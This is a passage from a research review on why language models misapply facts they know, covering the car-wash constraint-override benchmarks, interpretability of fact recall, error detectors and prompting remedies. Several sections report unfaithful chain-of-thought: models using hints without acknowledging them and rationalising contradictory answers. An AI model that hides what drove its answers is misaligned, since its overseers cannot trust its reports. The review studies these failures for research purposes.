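Li and colleagues conclude that both models know the constraint but that GPT-OSS-20B fails to use it. Both parts of this conclusion have problems.

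#### Does telling two wordings apart show knowledge?

The classifier's task was to separate two sets of prompts with different wording. A hidden state that records only the words "gift card" would help it tell them apart, even if the model didn't represent the fact that a car must be present to be washed. Li and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario together when dividing the data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising a scenario. But it could still learn phrasing common to many of the constraint-removed versions, such as mentions of asking a question or picking something up.

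The two versions of each scenario may have differed considerably in wording. The scenarios come from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, and Li and colleagues collected their data in May 2026, before the July tests on the closely matched pairs of CORE-100. If they used the benchmark's original rewrites, the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has 25 layers, the classifier reached 82.0% at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4. This early success would be expected if the classifier relied partly on wording, although a model can also retrieve some facts within its first few layers.

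Li and colleagues also checked that the classifier worked about equally well on both sets of prompts. This rules out a classifier that recognises only one set, but not one that relies on phrasing. A better test would be to train the classifier on some types of constraint and test it on others, using pairs of prompts that differ by a single word. The classifier's output should also stay the same when a prompt is reworded without changing whether the constraint applies.

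#### What did patching change?

The Qwen3-14B result is stronger evidence because it shows that the copied hidden state affected the answer. However, that state came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so the result shows that the model can use the constraint after reading it, not that the model had inferred it from the original prompt.

The copied state might also have carried a finished answer, such as "drive", rather than information about the constraint. If so, patching should have pushed the model strongly towards driving in the prompts with the constraint removed too. It pushed the model that way by only 0.84 nats, so a finished answer is probably not the whole explanation.

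Before patching, Qwen3-14B already gave the correct answer higher probability, by an average of 1.40 nats, or about 4 to 1. The average effect of patching therefore includes many prompts that the model already answered correctly, and it doesn't show how many wrong answers became right.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. Its written answers improved by almost 18 points when the prompt stated the constraint, so the model can clearly use this information. The patch failed, but it changed only one token's hidden state at one layer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing several layers might work. The measurement also used the model's immediate preference between answers. GPT-OSS-20B may work out its final answer while it writes its reasoning, in which case that preference would predict it poorly. It would help to know how much the preference changes when the model reads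 the constraint. If it barely changes, there was little for the patch to transfer.

A third measurement makes the contrast between the models less clear. If a model uses the information that the classifier detects, a stronger signal should accompany a stronger preference for the correct answer. The correlation was weak in both models, at 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B. By this measure, Qwen3-14B makes less use of the information, which is the opposite of what the patching results suggest.

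Li and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B as an example of a model that under-activates constraints. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also under-activated them in their data, but it over-activated them more often on CORE-100. How a model fails may therefore depend on how the pairs are written. The safest conclusion is that the hidden states of both models contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt. It is still unclear whether that information represents the constraint itself.

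### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

Researchers understand simple recall better, including the first step in answering the sports questions that PaLM sometimes got wrong. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

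The lookup has three main steps:

1. The first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. This is necessary because "Jordan" alone doesn't identify the athlete.
2. Layers 2 to 6 convert the combined name into a representation of the person that includes the sport. (The count starts at 0.) By layer 6, a simple readout could identify the sport with about 90% accuracy.
3. Later components, especially one in layer 16, read the sport from this representation and raise the probability of the matching word.

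The team could replace everything from layer 16 onwards at the name's last token with a simple readout and still get 98% of the athletes' sports right. They had much less success explaining how layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup. The lookup is spread over many neurons in several layers, and no single place stores one athlete's sport.

The team could read an athlete's sport from the model's hidden state almost as accurately when they gave the model only the athlete's name, with no surrounding text. The model therefore retrieves the sport whether or not anyone has asked about it. This may help explain why models have such ready access to facts that fit the topic but don't settle the question.

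The study describes successful recall, because the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The study therefore can't show which step fails when a model associates a basketball player with baseball.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeated part of the analysis on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The sport again became much easier to read between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8. But attention heads, which move information between tokens, still affected the result after layer 2, so gathering the name and looking up the sport may be less separate in these models than in Pythia.

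#### Adding up associations

A model also has to combine the subject of a question with what the question asks about it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that models mostly do this by addition. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise the probability of words connected with the Colosseum, and others raise the probability of countries. Both raise the probability of "Italy", so it becomes the most likely answer.

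Addition works well when only the right answer has strong support from both sides. But a wrong answer could win if one strong association makes up for weak support elsewhere. The car-wash curves look like this, since the need to have the car there shifted models towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance instead of deciding the answer. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the study of addition used short factual prompts, not everyday decisions.

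### How a model chains two facts

Some questions need two facts in sequence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a simplified copy of the model from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They then checked the main links by changing the original model's activity.

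Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So a wrong intermediate fact can lead to a wrong answer even if the model never writes that fact down. The trace also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. This shortcut gives the right answer here but could mislead the model if a question changed the relation between the two cities.

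### When a familiar name passes for a known fact

The same study suggests why a model sometimes answers a question it should decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote replies such as "I can't answer", and these are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Michael Jordan is a familiar name, and when asked which sport he plays, the model answered "basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

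This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The features for known people and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had apparently answered because Karpathy's name was familiar, then chosen a plausible paper. The error is a misapplied fact because it attributes a real paper to the wrong person.

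The mechanism explains why the model gave an answer at all, but not why it chose that paper over another. The evidence for it is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

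Other models seem to have similar mechanisms. Ferrando et al. (2024) found internal signals that indicate whether a model knows an entity, such as an athlete or a film. By changing these signals, they could make a model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew.

Recognising a name also seems much easier than knowing facts about its owner. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that even a model with 1.5 billion parameters could distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, though its size limited what it knew about the people. The familiarity signal worked for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. However, famous and invented names are the easiest to tell apart, and the signal would not warn of the Karpathy error, because the model recognises that name correctly.

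## Can these errors be detected from the model's reasoning or internal state?

To look for retrieved-knowledge errors without looking anything up, a person can read the model's reasoning trace or use a detector that scores each answer by how uncertain the model seems or by its hidden states. Both methods work less well for these errors than for many others, because a model often behaves much the same whether it recalls the wrong fact or the right one.

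### What a false fact in a trace can mean

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the trace to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer without going through the trace. The trace may then look convincing without showing how the model got its answer.

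Suppose a model writes "a league try is worth five points" and answers 21 to the invented rugby question. It may have used the 5 it had just written to get the answer. Or it may have reached 21 first and then written a value that fits. It may also have recalled the 5 internally before writing anything, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas without writing "Texas", and then used it for both the sentence and the answer. In that case, deleting the sentence would not change the answer, even though the sentence accurately describes the mistake.

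Changing the 5 to a 4 and letting the model continue tests the first possibility. If the answer becomes 18, the model used the written value. If it stays at 21, the model didn't rely on the sentence, but either of the other explanations could be right.

Changing the question helps to separate those two. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers vary the factors that a trace presents as decisive, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. A model that counts 5 points per try should answer 28 for four converted tries, and 19 for three tries with one missed conversion. There would be no reason to expect these answers from a model that had only associated 21 with three converted tries.

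A weaker sign is that the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Researchers often take this to mean that the model decided before it reasoned. But *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly when the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning traces were more common when that belief was weak.

### How early does the model settle on an answer?

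Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished reasoning trace. They trained a classifier on the model's hidden states, made the model answer immediately, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using only multiple-choice questions.

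On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the classifier and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the classifier's rate of improvement and Gemini's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's text was less reliable evidence of its answer even on hard questions.

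This is discouraging, because retrieved-knowledge errors often arise on recall questions. If the model already favours an answer when it starts writing, a false fact halfway through is less likely to be the cause of its final answer. But even when the answer is predictable from the start, the model may still change it if the reasoning doesn't support it.

The same study also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the classifier detected a large shift in the model's belief. These passages therefore usually indicate real uncertainty somewhere in the response, although the results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at that exact point.

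### Do models admit what influenced them?

Much of the evidence that reasoning traces are unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. Barez and colleagues describe one in which the correct option in the prompt's example questions was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on new questions and justified it at length without ever mentioning the pattern. Those models are old, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites similar work by Yanda Chen and colleagues on newer reasoning models, whose rate of acknowledging the hints they used was often below 20%. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the comparison tested only hints that encourage the model to agree with the user. Both findings can be true, since a model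 can be more faithful than its predecessors and still fail to mention most of the hints it uses.

These experiments test whether a model discloses an outside influence. They don't show whether a birth date in a reasoning trace produced the answer that follows it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. It gave 15 leading models pairs of yes-or-no questions with the two items swapped, such as (to invent an example) whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube and whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. Models sometimes answered no to both and wrote an argument for each. The study considers whether the change of wording makes the model recall different facts, in which case the traces could be faithful and the contradiction would come from faulty recall. It concludes that several lines of evidence favour rationalisation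 instead.

### When does a wrong step change the answer?

Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, replaced one step with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On MMLU, the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts category, though the global facts figure is based on only 54 continuations. The model generally followed the wrong step more often in subjects it was worse at.

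They also used the sports task on which PaLM had to name each athlete's sport. Their automatic scoring rule marked 85.1% of 228 continuations on this task as ending in a wrong answer. That figure is probably too high, and so probably overstates how much the answer depends on the trace. Two annotators read 35 continuations that the rule had marked wrong in the same group of tasks, and they agreed with only 60% of the labels. The rule had trouble with answers that are words or letters, and the sports task has yes-or-no answers. On MMLU, the annotators confirmed every "wrong" label in their sample.

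The kind of wrong step also mattered. On MMLU, steps that confidently asserted a wrong answer made 31.0% of continuations wrong, compared with 8.5% for steps that contradicted a factual premise. The second kind is closer to false recall, but as in the earlier recovery experiments, the model had already shown that it could answer the question.

Jia and Mu argue that traces are hard to monitor because the model ignores its written reasoning on easy questions and, on hard ones, follows an error before a monitor can intervene. The claim about easy questions seems too strong, because a model that ignores one planted step may still rely on the correct steps before it. The timing problem on hard questions matters less to someone who reads the finished trace before using the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model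 needs it to perform well, which would make traces most informative on hard questions.

### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer

A trace can also be right at every step and still end in a wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave five models problems about logical operators, which turn two true-or-false inputs into one output. Some operators were standard, such as AND, and others had invented names, such as DREM. Each prompt asked the model to apply an operator several times in a row and included a table of the operator's outputs, so the model didn't have to recall the definition.

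Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on the 450 seven-step problems. Each time, it worked through every step correctly and reached "True", but answered "False". Rao and colleagues showed these traces to Claude in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30. The same kind of error also accounted for 17 of Claude's 19 errors on chains that mix operators rather than repeat one.

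However, the effect is narrow. With eight steps, Claude made only five errors on 450 problems. When Rao and colleagues reran the 31 failed problems at temperature 0, the least random setting, the mismatch recurred only 46% of the time.

A model can get every fact and step in its trace right and still give an answer that doesn't match the last step. For example, it might calculate 3 × (4 + 2) = 18 and then answer 21. This isn't a retrieved-knowledge error, but checking only the facts and steps would miss it, so a reader also has to compare the last step with the answer.

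Claude's errors on two-step problems look more like override, in which a familiar rule seems to have displaced the one in the prompt. On all 14 DREM problems it got wrong, it gave the answer that AND would have given. Another way to identify the cause of an error is therefore to compare the wrong answer with the one a familiar rule would produce, which doesn't depend on the trace being faithful.

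### What a reader can still learn from a trace

A trace can help readers find errors even if they don't know whether it is faithful. If it falsely states that "a league try is worth five points", anyone can look up the value and redo the sum. The false fact is a reason to check the answer, whether or not it caused that answer. Some of the answers checked will be correct, since many of Gemini's traces with a false fact still ended correctly.

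Omissions are harder to spot because the reader must already know what is missing. When a model recommends walking to the car wash, everything it writes about the distance may be true, but it leaves out that the car has to be there. In many of its failures on the altered medical cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the deciding finding.

### How well do detectors work on Scientist QA?

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.58, the detector gives the wrong answer the higher score in 58% of such pairs.

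Hu and colleagues compared eight detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to Scientist QA. The last column covers only questions where they had verified that the model could recall the relevant facts about both scientists.

| Detector | What it uses | All questions | Facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Entropy | Uncertainty | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SeSE | Uncertainty | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Uncertainty | 0.580 | 0.593 |
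| ICR Probe | Hidden states | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Aiersilan-style | Hidden states | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | Scientists' profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Scientists' profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The uncertainty methods are barely better than chance, and the methods that read hidden states are only somewhat better. The contrastive check is nearly perfect, scoring 0.987, but it gets information that the other methods lack: the full profiles, provided after the model has answered. These contain the fact that decides the question, so a checker can work out which scientist is correct and flag any other answer. The high score therefore shows the value of good evidence, and Hu and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the other scores.

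Asking a model how confident it is detects errors better in some models than in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had an average stated confidence of 97.4 when it was right and 76.2 when it was wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning averaged 84.9 in both cases.

### Why repeated questions miss consistent errors

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree when someone asks the same question several times. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates

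$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If a model names Einstein ten times and Witten five times, $H$ is about 0.64 (with natural logarithms). If it names Einstein all 15 times, $H$ is 0, and it is also 0 if the model names Witten all 15 times. The score can't distinguish a stable error from stable knowledge. Many of Llama's known-fact errors on Scientist QA were similarly stable, which helps explain the low scores in the table.

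*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem on trivia and science questions. It called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all matched the model's original wrong answer. Across four models, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54.

Part of that result follows from the definition. Self-consistent errors have zero entropy on the samples used to select them, so an entropy-based detector can at best score them the same as correct answers. If 20% of correct answers vary between samples, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is worse than chance. The drop in other detectors' performance is more informative. The AUROC of a classifier trained on hidden states and tested on the same dataset fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86.

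Self-consistent errors also didn't become rarer in larger models, while inconsistent ones did. This suggests that larger models' remaining errors may be harder to catch by asking the same question again, although the largest model tested had only 72 billion parameters.

### Why hidden states look normal

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* offers an explanation for the limits of hidden-state detectors. The study separated errors driven by an association with the subject from other errors. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links to, is an error of the first kind. To classify each error, the researchers stopped the model from using the subject's name when it produced the answer. If this changed the answer's probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as association-driven.

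In LLaMA-3-8B, detectors that read hidden states or attention separated association-driven errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for other errors. The probability the model gave to its answer did no better than chance on association-driven errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. The hidden states mainly showed whether the model was recalling something about the subject, which it does in both "Obama studied in Chicago" and "Obama was born in Chicago". Association-driven errors made up 16% of all errors but about 29% of those about the most popular subjects, so a detector that works well on obscure people could fail on the people users ask about most.

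The researchers classified the errors by blocking attention, which partly guarantees that attention-based detectors will perform poorly. But detectors that use the hidden states at the subject's name or at the last token also performed poorly, even though the researchers didn't use those states to classify the errors.

Hidden states may also add little to the signals available from the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output-side signals into one strong detector. Adding hidden states raised the detector's AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

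A second model's hidden states may help more. Tan and colleagues had another model process the question and answer, then combined both models' signals. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The second model can supply knowledge that the first lacks or fails to use, so this method partially substitutes for looking up the answer.

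### Detectors built for reasoning traces

Most of these detectors give one score to a whole response, which doesn't show where a long trace went wrong. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) instead tries to find the first error by following the hidden states from step to step and looking for a sudden departure from the usual pattern of coherent reasoning. This could work better for arithmetic slips than for misapplied facts, since there may be no sudden departure if recalling the wrong sport's rule looks like ordinary recall.

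*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats hallucination as a state that develops over a reasoning trace, and updates its estimate of that state as the model writes. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, so people who can use a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

Including the reasoning trace doesn't always help detection. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) compared detection on the same Qwen3-8B answers with and without the trace, and found that the trace sometimes obscured the signs of a wrong answer. One difficulty is that a model can reach the same answer through many different traces, so a detector may pick up differences in wording that are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

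Poor labels can also inflate the scores of such detectors. Jia and Mu trained classifiers on hidden states to predict whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow an inserted error. Accuracy was 99.9% with labels from a simple keyword rule but 75.0% with labels from a language model that read the continuations, because the first classifier had mostly learned to recognise the type of inserted error.

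## What reduces these errors?

The remedy depends on the kind of error. If a model recalls that a rugby league try is worth 6 points, it needs the correct value. A model that recommends walking to the car wash to get the car washed usually needs no new fact, because it can explain when asked why the car has to be there. It needs to get better at selecting which facts to use for a given question.

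### Choosing traces by their facts

A model's traces for the same question can differ in how many false facts they contain. Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy would rise if a system kept only the better traces. They reused the 100 traces per question that they had sampled from Gemini-2.5-Flash and fact-checked with web search. For each question, they calculated the chance of drawing a correct answer from all the traces, from those that stated at least one fact, and from those whose facts were all correct.

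| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

These gains are simulated, but they don't come from easy questions producing cleaner traces, because each question counts equally in every row.

On SimpleQA-Verified, dropping traces that state no facts accounts for 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained, and checking the facts adds only 1.1. On EntityQuestions, the same two steps add 1.5 and 1.4 points, respectively. The first step takes much less work because a system can detect whether a trace states any facts without looking them up. To check the facts, Gekhman and colleagues ran a separate search for every fact in every trace.

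Checking facts one at a time works better for false recall than for the other kinds of error. A checker that sees only "a try is worth five points" might accept it because it is true of rugby union, even if the problem is about rugby league. Checking the stated facts also can't reveal a constraint that the trace leaves out.

A system that can search for each recalled fact can also search for the answer itself. The models in Scientist QA made almost no errors when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, which suggests that good documents can help a lot. Having to search for the documents could work less well, because the model has to detect that it needs a page and the search has to find the right one. A model that makes a known-fact error may not detect that need.

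Declining to answer is another option when the model's knowledge looks unreliable. Gekhman and colleagues left out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions because none of the traces for them stated only correct facts. A working system couldn't exclude such questions, but declining to answer them would often be sensible. However, a system that declines only when repeated answers disagree would still give the stable wrong answers that make up many known-fact errors.

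Developers could also train models to recall facts more reliably. Gekhman and colleagues suggest process rewards, which score the steps of a trace as well as its final answer, to encourage steps that the evidence supports. They didn't train a model this way, so their selection results show only that such traces are worth encouraging. A model could also earn the reward by listing safe facts that have little to do with the question.

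### Asking the model what the goal requires

The simplest remedy for override is to prompt the model to look for the missing constraint. Jo found that a structured prompt improved accuracy on the car-wash question, but any prompt that made a model recommend driving more often would also improve it. Li and colleagues therefore tested prompts on the matched pairs in CORE-100 and measured the change in selectivity, which falls if a model becomes cautious where no constraint applies.

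They put one of three instructions before each question: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps or resources. They also tried a fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and ask whether the answer would still work. They left this one out of their planned comparisons because it hints at what the test measures.

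| Change in selectivity | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine resource missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Six of the twelve changes in the first three columns are negative. After Li and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal was statistically significant. It missed fewer constraints and was slightly less cautious when there was none, both of which a real remedy should achieve. But the gain is small, and DeepSeek R1 was already one of the most selective models.

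The largest change was harmful. When DeepSeek R1 had to imagine a resource missing, it made the cautious choice in about 43% of its answers to the constraint-removed versions, up from 12%. It did not catch more of the real constraints, so a test with only trick questions would have shown almost no effect.

Li and colleagues say GPT-5.4's score on the original versions barely improved because it was already near the maximum. That isn't quite convincing, because the model still got 8.4% of those answers wrong, nearly all of them about objects that had to be present. Each of the four prompts raised the score by only 0.4 points. Even when told to list what the goal required, GPT-5.4 kept missing the car-wash type of constraint.

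The answer format may partly explain these results. Models had to put their choice on the first line, so a model that didn't reason beforehand would have chosen an option before it wrote any list of conditions. DeepSeek R1 always reasons before it answers, and it had both the clearest gain and the largest loss. The prompts might have helped or hurt more if every model had written its list first.

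#### Why did the same prompt look better on HOB?

On the older Heuristic Override Benchmark, where models answer in their own words, listing conditions appeared to help GPT-5.4. The share of the 500 prompts it answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. The score rose by 10.6 points on questions with a constraint and by 12.1 points on the rewrites without one, so extra caution can't explain the gain.

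Several differences between the tests could explain why their results differ. HOB's format lets a model list the conditions before it answers. Its scoring magnifies small changes, because one mistake in ten tries counts as a failure. HOB also uses a model to grade the answers. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with that grader on 87% and 75% of answers to the constraint-removed questions, compared with 89% to 97% on the others.

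Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose by 6.6 points with the same prompt, but this total is misleading. The score rose by 29.8 points on questions without a constraint and fell by 9.9 points on questions with one, which were the questions the prompt was supposed to help with.

CORE-100 is the better test of selectivity because people validated its pairs and a fixed rule extracts the models' choices. But Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt on four models, so their results are good evidence against these prompts but weaker evidence against prompting in general.

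### Do prompts and extra thinking make models too cautious?

Li and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in a companion study, which tested the same four kinds of prompt on ten models and an earlier set of 100 scenarios. On average, accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points when the constraint held and fell by 42 to 48 points when it didn't. They concluded that the prompts make models mention the constraint whether or not it applies, and that the models then give the cautious answer.

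The size of that fall is doubtful. Here are the two studies' results for the prompt to list conditions.

| Fall in accuracy when the constraint is removed | CORE-100 test | Companion study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 points | 44.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.7 points | 35.1 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.6 points | 53.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.3 points | 54.4 points |

(A negative number means that accuracy rose.)

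Differences in grading are a more likely reason for such a large gap than differences in the scenarios. In the CORE-100 test, a fixed rule extracted each model's choice. In the companion study, Qwen3-32B graded every answer, and Li and colleagues don't say whether its instructions described the constraint from the original version of the scenario. When they gave GPT-5.4 such a description for CORE-100, it marked as wrong nearly every correct answer to scenarios with the constraint removed.

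The companion study's test of longer thinking gives a stronger reason to suspect the grading. Li and colleagues gave four models thinking budgets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. When the constraint was absent, accuracy never exceeded 22% at any budget, far below the 60% to 79% the same models scored in the ordinary test. The size of the budget made almost no difference.

DeepSeek R1 has no adjustable thinking budget, so the setting had no effect on it. It should have scored about the same in the budget test as in the ordinary test, where it answered 76% of the constraint-removed questions correctly, but it scored between 17% and 20%. Extra thinking can't explain the drop, so something else must have changed between the two tests, most likely the grading. The published results also include an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

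The evidence that the budget made no difference is weak for a similar reason. Claude's minimum budget is 1,024 tokens, so its two lowest settings were the same. Li and colleagues also had to convert GPT-5.4's four budgets into three levels of effort.

It may still be true that prompts make models mention constraints indiscriminately, because the evidence doesn't come entirely from the grader. A simple word count also found such mentions in 84% to 96% of the answers. However, it counted an answer as mentioning the constraint if the answer shared just two content words with a description of it, which a long answer about washing a car could easily do by accident.

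Nobody tested thinking budgets on the validated pairs, so it is still unclear whether longer thinking makes models more selective. Extra thinking did reduce most models' known-fact errors on Scientist QA, but in everyday choices the model also has to decide whether a constraint applies.

### Warning the model about altered problems

When a model gives the standard solution to an altered problem, a natural remedy is to tell it to read the question literally. Yan and colleagues tried such an instruction on RoR-Bench. It raised scores on the altered text problems by about 5 points but lowered scores on the originals by about 3. Both effects were larger for GPT-4.5 on image problems, where it gained 23 points on the altered versions and lost 14 on the originals.

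Worked examples also helped. Adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt raised nine leading models' accuracy on the altered version by an average of 5.2 points, or 12.5 points when the prompt also included the instruction to read literally. Adding one example of a different altered problem raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and adding five raised it by 10.3. Even with five examples, o1 solved only 43.9% of the altered problems, about half its score on the originals.

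The biggest gains were on problems with no solution, such as the one about two cars driving away from each other. With the instruction and one example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3.1% to 11.3%. The example probably teaches the model that "no solution" is an acceptable answer, but it could also make the model give that answer too often.

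Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote prompts that told models not to use outside knowledge, make assumptions about missing information or add commentary. All five open-weights models they tested solved more of the 149 altered puzzles with these instructions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| LLaMA | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
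| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Each model's score rose by 7 to 15 puzzles. Any one of these gains could be partly luck, but it is encouraging that all five models improved. The prompts also dictated the output format, so some of the improvement may come from tidier answers that were easier to grade.

Banning outside knowledge is also a poor remedy for puzzles that require it. A model that strictly obeyed the ban could not solve either version of the riddle about the hungry lions, because both require knowing how long a lion can survive without food. The ban helps only with puzzles whose text contains all the necessary information, such as the one where all the ants walk clockwise.

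### Making the model check the evidence for a diagnosis

In medicine, Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate remedy called ECR-Agent, which makes a language model work through a diagnosis in fixed stages so that it can't go straight from a familiar set of symptoms to a familiar disease.

1. The model lists the diagnoses that first come to mind. Separately, it summarises the case without reference to any diagnosis and records each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
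2. The agent searches medical sources for evidence that would distinguish the candidate diagnoses, and labels how each piece supports or counts against them.
3. For each candidate, the agent asks what else the patient should have if that diagnosis were right. It goes back to the case to look for those findings and lowers the candidate's score if they are missing.
4. The agent adds up the evidence, looks up similar past cases and gives a final diagnosis.

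In the example of the young smoker with sudden chest pain, the first stage should put his earlier blood clot on the list of findings even if the model's reasoning already points to a collapsed lung. The second should make the model reason about what a clot suggests, and the third should reveal whether he lacks any expected signs of a collapsed lung. These stages correspond to GPT-5's failures, in which it overlooked the deciding finding, reasoned too little about it or explained it away.

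The agent also learns from practice cases. When it gets one wrong, GPT-5 provides up to three rounds of critical feedback. The agent then stores the successful reasoning, along with an updated summary of the evidence for each disease.

Chen and colleagues report that the agent outperforms existing systems on MedEinst. The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because its practice cases come from the same source as the test cases and cover the same 49 diseases. Chen and colleagues also prepared 10,689 pairs of training cases with the method that produced the test pairs, so the agent may have learned which findings that method tends to swap. Cases from real patients, or diseases missing from its practice cases, would be a harder test.

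An agent that always rejected the most familiar diagnosis would have a low Bias Trap Rate but would misdiagnose many ordinary patients. Chen and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of all pairs in which a system diagnoses both cases correctly. GPT-5 without the agent has a robust accuracy of about 16%.

### Why fixing the exceptions can make a model worse overall

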